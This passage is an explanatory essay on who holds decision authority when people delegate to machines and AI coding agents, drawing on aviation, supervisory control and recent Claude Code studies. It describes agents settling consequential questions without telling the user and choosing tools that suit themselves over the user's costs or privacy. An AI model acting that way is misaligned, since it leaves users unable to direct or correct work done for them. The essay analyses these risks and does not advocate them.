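# Who should decide in human–machine systems: the user's authority and the tool's technical choices

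## What does it mean to stay in command while a tool makes the technical choices?

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and one of its long-standing problems is how to split a job between the two. Designers have to decide which functions people perform and which machines perform, which researchers call function allocation. They also have to decide which choices belong to the machine and which to the operator, the person who uses or supervises the machine and ought to be directing it. Sometimes the two will disagree. Much of the research began with cockpits and remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and the same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks for a user.

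Suppose a hairdresser asks a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software) for a web page where customers can book appointments. She might choose the database that will store the bookings, the libraries (ready-made pieces of code) that will draw the calendar and the company that will host the page, and leave only the coding to the agent. Or she might describe what the page should do, set a monthly budget, and let the agent choose everything else. Both approaches could produce a page with identical code.

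Planning decisions in this job settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They include whether customers should pay a deposit and how late they may cancel. Execution decisions are the practical and technical choices about how to do the job, such as which database to use. If the hairdresser names the database herself, she is making both kinds. Delegation here means that she gives the agent a goal and some limits and leaves the steps to it, so she keeps the planning and hands over the execution.

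The line between the user's decisions and the tool's technical choices isn't sharp. Even a technical choice such as which database to use can determine what the page costs each month, where the customers' phone numbers are stored, and whether another programmer could take the page over later. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) leave a version of this question open for developers: if the user does the long-term planning, what planning should the agent do?

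Doing a task also differs from having authority over it. The agent types all the code in both versions of the job, but the versions differ in who holds decision authority, the right to settle a given choice, whoever carries it out. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, find the same ambiguity in the word "autonomy". People use it to mean self-sufficiency, the ability to work without outside help, as when a Roomba vacuums a room. They also use it to mean self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover largely lacked because NASA engineers directed it closely. A coding agent that could build the whole page unaided, but must wait for the hairdresser's word at every step, has plenty of self-sufficiency and almost no self-directedness, which the label "semi-autonomous" would hide.

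Final authority is the right to prevail when person and machine disagree. The hairdresser can let the agent choose the database and still keep the right to say "no, change it". A user can therefore hand over a decision without giving up command, at least in principle.

### Commander-in-chief or better judge

Suppose the hairdresser has kept her appointments in a spreadsheet for years and wants the new page to store its bookings there. The agent warns her that two customers who book at the same moment could get the same slot. She tells it to use the spreadsheet anyway.

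On one view, the human is commander-in-chief. She sets the aims, delegates as much as she likes, and can overrule the tool on anything, including technical points on which she is wrong. The fullest early statement of this view comes from aviation. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum, defined automation as a tool or resource in the hands of a human operator, and added that a tool is still a tool if it has some capacity to learn and to proceed independently. The argument starts from the operator's ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations give the pilot in command "essentially unlimited authority" to meet that responsibility. Billings treated this as an axiom of civil aviation and derived from it the conditions for effective command. The operator must be involved, which requires being informed, and must be able to monitor the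 automated systems, which therefore have to behave predictably. The systems must also monitor the operator, since people fail too, and this mutual monitoring works only if each side has information about what the other is trying to do.

Billings also argued that machines could not do the mechanical part of flying alone, because flying is not a fully controlled process. Weather is hard to predict, and aircraft fail in ways their designers did not foresee. In 1989, a United DC-10 suffered a catastrophic engine failure at Sioux City and a United 747 lost a cargo door. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies when experience doesn't cover the case. Billings thought that no computer then had this flexibility and that perhaps none ever would.

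Of these two arguments, the one about surprises concerns the machines of 1991 and weakens as machines improve. The one about responsibility applies however good the machine is, because the hairdresser is still responsible if two customers turn up for the same chair. *Automation*, a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard, gives both kinds of reason. It requires automated systems to keep the user in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail, and it credits the rule to Billings's 1997 book.

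The opposing view rests on the tool's competence. A coding agent may be able to draw on far more examples of booking systems than a hairdresser has ever seen. If it chooses databases better than she does, her veto will mostly make the page worse. Feng and colleagues are wary of agents that run with no user involvement, since simple errors can compound over many steps, and they allow that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they also think developers may sometimes be able to show that a user's intervention degrades the result, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow. They offer this as a possibility and report no measurement of how often it happens. Even supporters of human command accept some exceptions. Billings accepted that automation must take over tasks too fast for people to perform, and the FAA makes an exception to its guidance on user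 override when the user has no time to decide.

Both positions allow an agent to choose the database without being asked. They differ on how much weight the hairdresser's objection should carry if she makes one. Under the first, her objection is an order, and the agent must follow it because she carries the responsibility. Under the second, it is evidence about what would make a good booking page, and rather weak evidence on a subject she doesn't know. The argument from competence doesn't cover every decision, since being good at judging databases doesn't qualify an agent to judge whether her regular customers would resent a deposit.

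### From the Fitts list to supervisory control

A famous early attempt to divide work by competence came from the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, in work on the design of air traffic control. Fitts drew up a list of what people do better and what machines do better. People, on this list, are better at:

- detecting faint light or sound, and perceiving patterns in them
- improvising and using flexible procedures
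- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time
- inductive reasoning and judgment

Machines are better than people at responding fast, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces this list as the best-known case of comparison allocation, which gives each function to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better. Designers have also used cruder strategies. In leftover allocation, the machine gets everything that engineers can automate and people get the rest. A coding agent that does all the work and turns to the hairdresser only for passwords is, in effect, following this strategy. In economic allocation, whichever is cheaper gets the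 job.

Comparison allocation at least takes some account of the person, but it had critics. Inagaki reports complaints that the list is too general and contains no quantities. Applying it requires data on how people and machines perform in the particular context, and such data mostly don't exist. The comparison can also change during a working day, since an operator who outperforms the machine in the morning may do worse than it when tired or short of time. Fitts compared people with "present-day machines", and Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, judges that sensors and computers have since overtaken people on many of the items that Fitts gave to humans. No agreed successor to the list has appeared, and the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* suggests that this may be because sensors and computers keep improving. A designer using the 1951 list would have classed choosing a database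 as judgment and given it to the hairdresser, a decision that now looks doubtful.

The list sorts functions by who performs them well, but it doesn't cover who prevails in a disagreement, and better data wouldn't fill that gap. Someone could follow the list exactly and still not know what should happen to the spreadsheet.

It also assigns each function permanently, whereas pilots reassign functions during a flight. In Inagaki's example, pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during takeoff, often hand both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back during the descent. A designer who had to assign these two functions permanently would have only four options, none of them practical. Researchers call it trading when a function passes from person to machine or back during operation, and trading of authority when the right to decide passes with it. The hairdresser trades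 authority when she lets the agent pick the database on Monday and takes the choice back on Thursday, after seeing the bill.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine that does the detailed control itself. According to Johnson and colleagues, Sheridan and Verplank thought that the devices needed for complete autonomy, and the understanding needed to build them, did not exist, so they looked to supervisory control for some of the same benefits.

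In one manipulator system then under development at MIT, for example, the operator stored a short program for getting a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the resistance exceeded a limit the operator had set, the nut was still on, and the arm went back for another turn. Otherwise, the nut was free and that part of the task was over. The operator could halt the arm with a stop button or take over by pulling on the control stick. The operator thus decided what counted as "off", and the computer applied that test after each turn. The hairdresser could similarly require that no slot ever go to two customers, and let the agent find a database that meets this requirement.

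### Placing the booking page on the scales

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, which made their report famous. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or wasn't. Inagaki gives the simplified version in general use. The right-hand column below applies it to the hairdresser's database.

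| Level | Division between computer and person | Choosing the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The computer gives no help | She finds and picks one herself |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options | The agent lists every suitable database |
| 3 | It narrows the options to a few | The agent shows her three |
| 4 | It suggests one | The agent recommends one and does nothing further |
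| 5 | It carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The agent installs it after she agrees |
| 6 | It allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent installs it in ten minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | It acts, then always informs the person | The agent installs it and reports the choice |
| 8 | It acts, and informs the person only on request | She finds out if she asks |
| 9 | It acts, and determines whether to inform the person | She may or may not find out |
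| 10 | It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Her objection has no effect |

Level 5 is called management by consent because the machine acts only after the person approves. Level 6 is called management by exception because the machine acts unless the person objects. If a hairdresser is busy cutting hair and doesn't look at her phone, the work stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

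The hairdresser who names her own database is at level 1 for that choice. If she leaves it to the agent, she is probably at level 7 or 8, depending on whether the agent tells her what it picked. The level applies only to that choice, and a coding agent makes many choices in building one page, each of which can be at a different level. Johnson and colleagues point out that the scale's original title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that three pages of detail shrank to a short list as later researchers applied it to whole systems. Sheridan and Verplank also didn't mean the scale as a guide to design, although critics later faulted it for giving no such guidance. Some researchers object to any single scale; Shneiderman (2020), for example, treats human control and computer automation as separate dimensions.

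A later refinement, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each class to a different degree within one system. In the booking job, acquisition covers reading the hairdresser's existing files and looking up the prices and limits of the available databases. Analysis covers estimating which databases would cope with her busiest Saturday and at what cost. Selection is choosing one, and action is installing it and writing the code.

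This shows differences that a single number hides. A hairdresser who uses her own knowledge to tell the agent which database to use has automated only the action. If she first asks the agent for a comparison and then chooses, she has also automated acquisition and analysis, but selection is still hers. If she delegates the choice, the agent performs all four functions. Her authority depends on the earlier functions as well as on selection, because they supply the information she uses to choose. Inagaki illustrates automated acquisition with an airliner's fire warning. When an engine catches fire late in the takeoff run, the system detects the fire but delays the bell until the aircraft has climbed to a certain height, perhaps 400 feet, or until some seconds have passed. There are good reasons not to startle the crew at that moment, but the designers have still determined what the pilots will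 know while they decide.

Feng and colleagues approach the matter from the user's side and describe a whole job, where the older scale describes one step. They set out five roles that a user can have:

- The operator does the planning and most of the deciding, and the agent helps on request. (This is a narrower use of "operator" than the one in human factors.) The hairdresser would be building the page herself, with an agent that completes her code and answers questions.
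- The collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, can edit its plan, and can take over its work at any time.
- The consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. She may have no way to take control or edit the output directly, but she can pause the agent and ask for changes.
- The approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, such as a missing password, or needs a signature on a consequential action.
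- The observer can read a log of what the agent does and can press an emergency off-switch. She cannot give input or change its course.

The approver is at level 5 of the older scale only for the few actions that need her signature. The agent settles everything else alone, so on most choices she is at level 7 or beyond. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between a consultant and an approver with a research report. An agent with a consultant may ask what she wants from the report, while an agent with an approver has already chosen the format and asks her to confirm it. For the booking page, the agent would ask a consultant, "What do your customers find confusing at the moment?" and an approver, "Shall I publish this?"

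The observer has final authority only in its weakest form, because she can stop the whole job but can't get the page built with a different database.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's capability does not determine its autonomy. Their running example keeps the model, the software tools, the computer and the request the same and varies only the user's role. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before each action, or let a modestly capable one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. The argument rests on worked sketches, not user trials, but the sketches are enough to show that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. An agent's ability to choose a database well therefore does not by itself show that its developers should let it choose.

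### Formal and real authority

The levels and roles mostly describe who has the right to choose, approve, veto or stop. A person can hold such a right and still have little control over what is decided. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss has the right to pick a project but must work to find out which projects are good. If only her subordinate has found out, she does best to accept the subordinate's recommendation, provided that their interests are close enough, because a blind pick could turn out far worse. The subordinate then has real authority without having disobeyed her, and she keeps only formal authority.

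Unlike an employee, a coding agent has no career to protect, and the harm may come simply from a default that suits most projects but not this one. Still, the gap in knowledge between user and agent has the same effect. Say the agent recommends a database that the hairdresser has never heard of and asks for her approval. She has no grounds to refuse, so she agrees, and she agrees again to the next eleven requests. On the ten-level scale this is management by consent, but apart from clicking to approve twelve requests, she has no more real authority than she would at level 7.

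Giving users a menu of options doesn't necessarily keep them in command. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party fetches the options and can filter them, and the other has no independent way to learn what they are. When the agent gives the hairdresser three databases to choose from, it has already decided which three she sees.

Billings saw this danger in the cockpit without using the economists' terms. More information, complexity and automation could isolate pilots from their aircraft and make them less aware of its state, so much that Billings asked whether they would remain fully in command. The regulations still gave them as much authority as before. Billings's conditions for command (involvement, information and the ability to monitor) make most sense as conditions for real authority, since a pilot who meets none of them is still legally the pilot in command.

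The hairdresser loses more real authority over some parts of the job than others. She knows more than the agent about deposits and cancellations, so her authority over them is real as well as formal. She can regain some real authority over the database by asking for answers in terms she can judge: what it will cost each month, whether two people can ever get the same slot, and whether she can take her customer list elsewhere. If she can't tell whether those answers are true, she can still say no but has no particular reason to.

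## Does giving the tool more authority take authority from the user?

The ten-level scale puts every arrangement on a single line, from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores her. Anyone who thinks this way will expect the user to lose some control with each gain in automation. The hairdresser would then have to choose between a more capable agent and more say over her booking page. The Society of Automotive Engineers adopted a similar scale for cars. At level 0 the driver does all the steering and braking, and at level 5 the car drives as well as a human in every situation.

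Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers often don't have to trade human control for computer automation, though he says that several works, including one of his own textbooks, taught that they do. He treats the two as separate axes rather than opposite ends of one line. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano are high on human control and low on automation, because the rider and the pianist want the skill itself. Airbags and pacemakers are low on human control and high on automation, because they have to act before anyone could intervene. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both.

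A thermostat is one of his examples. The resident sees the room's temperature, changes the setting and hears the heating come on, and the thermostat then holds the room at the temperature she chose. Without it, she would have to switch the heating on and off herself, and she couldn't keep the bedroom at 18 degrees while she slept. The thermostat takes over many small decisions about switching, and in return she can decide how warm the room will be overnight.

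So a single scale from the user's authority to the tool's describes a whole job poorly. For any one decision, though, giving the tool more authority does leave the user with less. If the agent picks the database, the hairdresser hasn't picked it, even if she can reverse the choice later. Whether she has less authority over the whole job depends on which decisions she hands over and how much of the job is still determined by the ones she keeps.

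### What the camera user keeps

A phone camera is a harder test than a thermostat because a photograph depends on more than one number. The user decides where to point the camera, when to press the button and how far to zoom. She can turn the flash on or off, or let the camera decide. She can also choose portrait or panorama mode, and adjust the brightness and cropping afterwards. The camera sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts for difficult light.

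Shneiderman rates this design high on both axes, but he acknowledges that the automatic focus makes mistakes, such as focusing on a nearby bush instead of the person standing just behind it. Knowledgeable users can correct this by touching the person on the screen, so they have delegated focusing but kept final authority over it. Users who don't know about this option formally have the same authority, but they can't use it to correct the focus.

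Some of the camera's technical choices also depend on what the picture is for. Suppose the hairdresser photographs a client in front of the salon window and wants a silhouette to show the outline of the cut. Software that compensates for a wide range of light will probably brighten the client's face, which is what most people would want, but not what she wants. She'll notice because the screen shows roughly the picture she'll get, and she can easily try again. Shneiderman's design principles include both features: a continuous display of whatever the user is working on, and actions that are quick and reversible. She can't see her booking page's database in this way. The page looks the same on her phone whether the database is good or bad, and the difference may only appear on a busy Saturday.

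It's also unclear what the control axis measures. Shneiderman compares pumps that give pain relief to hospital patients. With one, the patient squeezes a trigger to control the dose, the frequency and the total amount, within safety limits such as a wait of 6 to 10 minutes between doses. His preferred pump keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose the dose. That may well be better medicine, since patients know how much pain they are in and mostly don't know what dose is safe. But he puts both pumps high on human control, even though the patient no longer chooses the dose with the second. "Control" here seems to mean getting the result one wants, which a person can do without making the choices that lead to it.

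Shneiderman gives no method for scoring a product's level of human control or automation, and he names objective measures of control and autonomy as a direction for research. His examples show that automation and control can rise together in some products, but not how common this is or whether it holds for a tool that makes hundreds of choices the user never sees.

### Who decides what in Claude Code

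Coding agents leave transcripts, so researchers can count the decisions made in a session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It examines who made the substantive decisions, whereas an earlier Anthropic report tracked how often people approve the agent's actions automatically.

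A Claude model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It labelled each one as a planning decision or an execution decision, such as which file to change or which command to run, and attributed it to the user or the agent. The user's share per session averaged about 70% for planning decisions and 20% for execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That is a fair description of the averages, although 30% of the planning is quite a lot to leave to the agent.

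The study also found that each prompt led to around ten agent actions on average, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. The average was about eight in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions. Taken alone, these figures seem to fit the older idea of a single scale, on which the agent does more as the user decides less.

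The results on expertise complicate that picture. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely she framed her directions, what she asked the agent to verify, and whether she tended to correct the agent or the other way around. A user didn't need programming skill to count as an expert. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the case that it mishandles at the end of the month.

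| Measure | Novice | More expert users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's actions per prompt | about 5 | 12 (expert) |
| Agent's words of output per prompt | about 600 | 3,200 (expert) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after the session hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

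A session counted as a "verified success" only if the model judged that the user had done what she set out to do and found at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's own confirmation. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate users, so working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

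The success rates are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, subject and month, and the user's broad type of occupation, but the action counts in the table are raw. With similar controls, each step up the expertise scale goes with about 9% more actions, which compounds to roughly 40% from novice to expert. The raw gap is 140%, so much of it probably reflects differences in the work that experts and novices bring.

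Even the smaller gap fits Shneiderman's argument. A person who knows what she wants can put more of her decisions into one instruction, so the agent can go further before it needs another. A long run of actions may therefore mean that the user has specified the job well, or that she has left the planning to the agent. The hairdresser could do both in one session, since she is an expert on appointments and a novice on databases.

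All of these figures depend on how a model labelled transcripts, and Anthropic sells the product it studied. To protect privacy, no researcher read individual transcripts, so the checks were indirect. Over 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes in the automatic logs, and the labels agreed with those of a stronger reference model in most sessions. These checks support the labels about code changes more strongly than the labels about who decided what.

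The ratings for expertise and success also draw on some of the same evidence. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests then count as verification, so part of the link between expertise and success may come from the method. Anthropic could not see what happened after a session, including whether anyone used the code. The study also leaves out sessions in which a script runs the agent without a conversation. These are a substantial share of the total, and people presumably make fewer of the decisions in them.

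### How a database can settle the way a salon works

Even if every label were correct, the 70% figure wouldn't show that users controlled what they got. It counts every decision equally, and an execution decision can settle a planning question that nobody raised. This second problem is the most serious objection to the idea that people can safely keep the "what" and hand over the "how".

The choice of programming language shows how uncertain the boundary is. Anthropic's classifier counts it as execution, but *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) describes the choice of languages, frameworks and libraries as a foundational phase of software development, in which teams weigh suitability, quality and cost. A user who leaves all these choices to an agent has delegated decisions that a software team would discuss at length.

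Agents do make these choices when users leave them open. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran Claude Code on real software projects 2,430 times, with open-ended requests that named no product. They point out that when a developer says "add a database" and leaves the rest to the agent, it installs a database, connects it and commits the code rather than just suggesting one. Across the study, the agent's most common single choice was to build its own solution instead of adopting an existing product, which it did in 12 of the 20 categories of tool. This choice affects who will maintain the software in two years. Amplifying (2026), the business behind the study, sells software companies advice on how agents choose their products, so it has an interest in presenting these choices as important, but the basic observation about what the agent does is easy to check.

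In the booking page example, the hairdresser asks for a page where customers can book, sets a budget of $20 a month, and says that no slot must ever go to two customers. The agent needs somewhere to store the bookings. Suppose it picks a hosted database, run by another company, because this is quick to set up and free for small amounts of data. The page works by the end of the evening.

In the spring, the bookings outgrow the free plan and the database starts to cost $25 a month. The agent kept to her budget when it built the page, but she is over it now. A database file on the same server as the page might have cost nothing extra, although someone would have had to look after the backups. She might have accepted either arrangement, but she didn't know there was a choice.

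Her customers' names and phone numbers are stored by a company she has never dealt with, possibly in another country. The agent also added a notes box to each booking, and she has been using it to record which customers react badly to hair dye, so she is now storing health information with that company without having decided to.

The rule about slots causes the worst trouble. To enforce it, the agent gave each appointment one unbroken stretch of the hairdresser's time and set up the database to reject any overlap. But hair dye takes perhaps half an hour to work, and she normally fits in a quick cut for somebody else while she waits, which the page prevents. One sentence from her on the first evening would have been enough to avoid this. Now the agent would have to change how the database records an appointment, change every part of the page that reads appointments, and convert several months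 of real bookings.

Whether to serve two customers at once is a decision about how to run a salon, but a technical rule determined the answer. Nobody overruled her, and the agent was following her own instruction about slots. A classifier run on the transcript would probably attribute most of the planning to her, since she set the budget and the rule about slots. It would have no basis for including the question of overlapping appointments, because neither she nor the agent mentioned it.

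Later changes can repeat the problem. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) notes that a system's architecture encodes the reasons for its structure, and that AI-generated code doesn't automatically respect them. Suppose the hairdresser gets her overlapping appointments and six months later asks the agent for text-message reminders. If nothing in the code explains why some appointments overlap, the agent could mistake the overlaps for a bug and remove them.

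### Which choices have to reach her

The natural reply is that the hairdresser needs to make only the technical choices that have consequences like these. Most technical choices make no difference to her, such as what the files are called or which of two similar libraries draws the calendar. If the agent asked about all of them, she would soon stop reading. She could leave nearly all of the execution to the agent and still direct the job, provided that it brought her the few choices that affect her aims.

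This reply seems right, but it demands a lot of the agent, which has to recognise when a choice has effects outside the code. This looks feasible for money and privacy, since an agent can check whether a step opens an account, starts a charge or sends customers' details to another company. It then has to explain the choice in terms she can judge, such as "This one is free now and about $25 a month once you get busy, and another company will hold your customers' phone numbers."

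The agent also has to ask while the answer is still easy to act on. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of Claude Code, recommends a "plan mode" that separates exploration and planning from coding, because an agent that goes straight to code may solve the wrong problem. A plan could show the hairdresser, together, the choices that would be hard to change later, before any bookings depend on them.

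The overlapping appointments are harder to catch because a check for charges or outside companies would miss them. The agent would need to know how salons work or find out. It could, for example, make up a busy Saturday's appointments and ask her to book them as she normally would. She'd run into the problem within minutes, much as the photographer sees the brightened face on the screen.

Another difficulty is that the agent now decides which questions are worth raising. On the ten-level scale, a computer that decides whether to inform the person is at level 9, and the agent operates at that level whenever it settles a question without telling the user. The hairdresser can narrow its discretion with standing instructions to tell her about any new charge, any company that will receive her customers' details, and anything that would take more than an hour to undo. Such instructions cover only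 the kinds of trouble she can foresee.

She may also need to know the agent's reasons. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* proposes that teams choosing a technology consider how well AI models write code for it. That is sensible, since an agent that knows a database well will probably make fewer mistakes with it. But it also gives the agent a reason to choose whatever it already handles best, and if that reason outweighed her costs or her customers' privacy, she ought to know.

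### What people say they want

Surveys offer some support for having the agent do most of the work while the person makes the final decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, such as booking travel, scheduling appointments and coping with emotional distress. When asked how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, people chose "the entire amount" in 15% of cases, "none" in 16%, and something in between in the rest. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support.

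Wheeler and colleagues argue that delegation has several dimensions: how much of the task the AI does, how involved the person stays, who leads, and whether a person still approves or can override consequential actions. They report that participants often wanted the AI to do much of the task while a person kept oversight or final authority. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

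The counts support that claim less strongly than the summary suggests. Of 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task, 48.0% were requests for it to act on the person's behalf or produce the result itself, and 66.2% were requests for help or collaboration (an answer could count as both). Only 8.8% explicitly left review, approval or the final decision to the person. Many people may take it for granted that they could say no to a tool, so the low figure doesn't mean the rest would give up the final decision. But the survey had no rating question about final authority, so "often" is hard to support.

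The study's statistics give some support to both sides of the argument over whether involvement and automation are separate axes or a single line. After adjusting for other answers, the researchers found no clear relation between how much collaboration people thought a task needed and how much of it they would hand over. This is what one would expect if the axes were separate, as Shneiderman thinks. But people who wanted the AI to take more of a lead also wanted it to do more of the work, which looks more like a single line.

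In a larger survey of paid work, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. The five-level Human Agency Scale they used runs from an agent that does the task alone to one that cannot function without continuous human involvement. In 47 occupations, workers most often chose the middle level, an equal partnership. On 47.5% of the tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Stanford SALT Lab's web page for the project adds that the workers' level was two levels higher on 16.4% of tasks.

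Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so the answers don't necessarily show that workers wanted more authority. A worker who answered "considerable" may have thought that the AI wasn't good enough to work alone. Of the workers who voiced concerns about AI in their daily work, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy, capability or reliability. The workers answered between January and May 2025, and those who wanted to stay involved because the tools made mistakes might answer differently about better tools.

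Other people want to keep the work itself. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks overall, but only 17.1% in arts, design and media, where one participant welcomed help with tedious workflow but ruled out "content creation". Wheeler and colleagues likewise found that people who worried about a less exciting or fulfilling life wanted less automation. An agent that left every planning decision to these people but took over the execution would be doing the part they want to keep. They resemble Shneiderman's pianist more than the hairdresser, who doesn't want to write code.

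Preferences like these are a reason to let people keep certain decisions, particularly if one thinks the user ought to be in command, but they are poor evidence about which design works. The scenarios in Wheeler and colleagues' survey were hypothetical, and most respondents were already familiar with AI. Someone who says she wants to approve major changes hasn't yet seen which changes an agent would treat as major. The hairdresser might ask to approve major changes, approve everything the agent showed her, and still lose her overlapping appointments.

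A better test would give similar users the same agent and vary which decisions it brought to them. Several months later, the researchers would check whether the software did what its users wanted, including things they had never thought to mention.

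## How does an operator who keeps the final say lose control?

Researchers in aviation and industrial control have run tests of roughly this kind for decades. They give similar operators the same job, vary how much of it the machine does, and compare the results, including when the machine makes a mistake. In many of these tests, the operator keeps final authority and can refuse whatever the machine proposes. She may still lose control because she stops following the process, can't tell what the machine is doing, considers only the options it offers, or trusts it when she shouldn't.

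### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the tasks that automation leaves to the operator of an industrial plant. If the operator is simply given whatever has not been automated, the result can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for doing them. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

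Bainbridge thought nobody could do the monitoring properly. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Having operators log the readings was a classic way to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

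An operator who does notice a fault may not know enough to deal with it. While she controls a plant by hand, she builds a picture of what the process is doing, what it will do next and what she plans to do about it. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel for the process. An operator who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has had no time to do this. She has to act on very little information, just when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. (Her skills may also have faded gradually through lack of use.) Researchers call such an operator "out of the loop", meaning that she no longer follows the process well enough to step in.

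Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. Designers often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If one doesn't, she has to set her judgment against a machine that was installed because human judgment wasn't good enough. Bainbridge suggested that a computer whose detailed decisions need human monitoring should use methods, and a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Performance can also suffer if the operator works everything out for herself as well. In one study that Bainbridge cites, operators did worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too.

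*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies and on experience of real plants. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested part of it experimentally. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that offers the kind of decisions a specialist would make, and then had to carry on after it failed. The researchers measured situation awareness, which is roughly how well a person knows what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because a person who is given a route doesn't need to work through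 the information required to choose one.

A small experiment with pilots supports this. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014), 12 professional pilots did three tasks at once in a flight simulation: tracking, monitoring and attacking targets. Only the attack task ever had automated help. With full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon on its own. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the final decision about the weapon, even though full automation should have left them more attention for monitoring. Making that decision may have kept them alert for the other tasks, but the result doesn't show why they were faster, and 12 pilots are too few to settle the matter.

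The evidence from driving is less consistent. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers using either system had worse situation awareness than manual drivers if they were also doing something else. Highly automated cars give drivers more opportunity to do something else, since drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies finding a poor level of mental workload and others finding about the same level as in manual driving.

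How much a slow recovery matters depends on whether the operator can stop the process. Bainbridge saw no great difficulty where shutting down was simple and cheap, because the system could shut itself down. A crew can't shut down an aircraft in flight. The hairdresser can take her booking page offline and answer the phone for an afternoon, so she can take an hour to work out what went wrong. But she first has to know that something is wrong, and automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. If her agent found clashing appointments each night and moved one of them, the page would look normal while the fault causing the clashes got worse.

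### When the machine does something unexpected

An alert operator can still be wrong about what the machine is doing. This happens easily with machines that have several modes, because the same input does different things in different modes. When the machine does something the operator didn't expect and can't explain, researchers call it an automation surprise.

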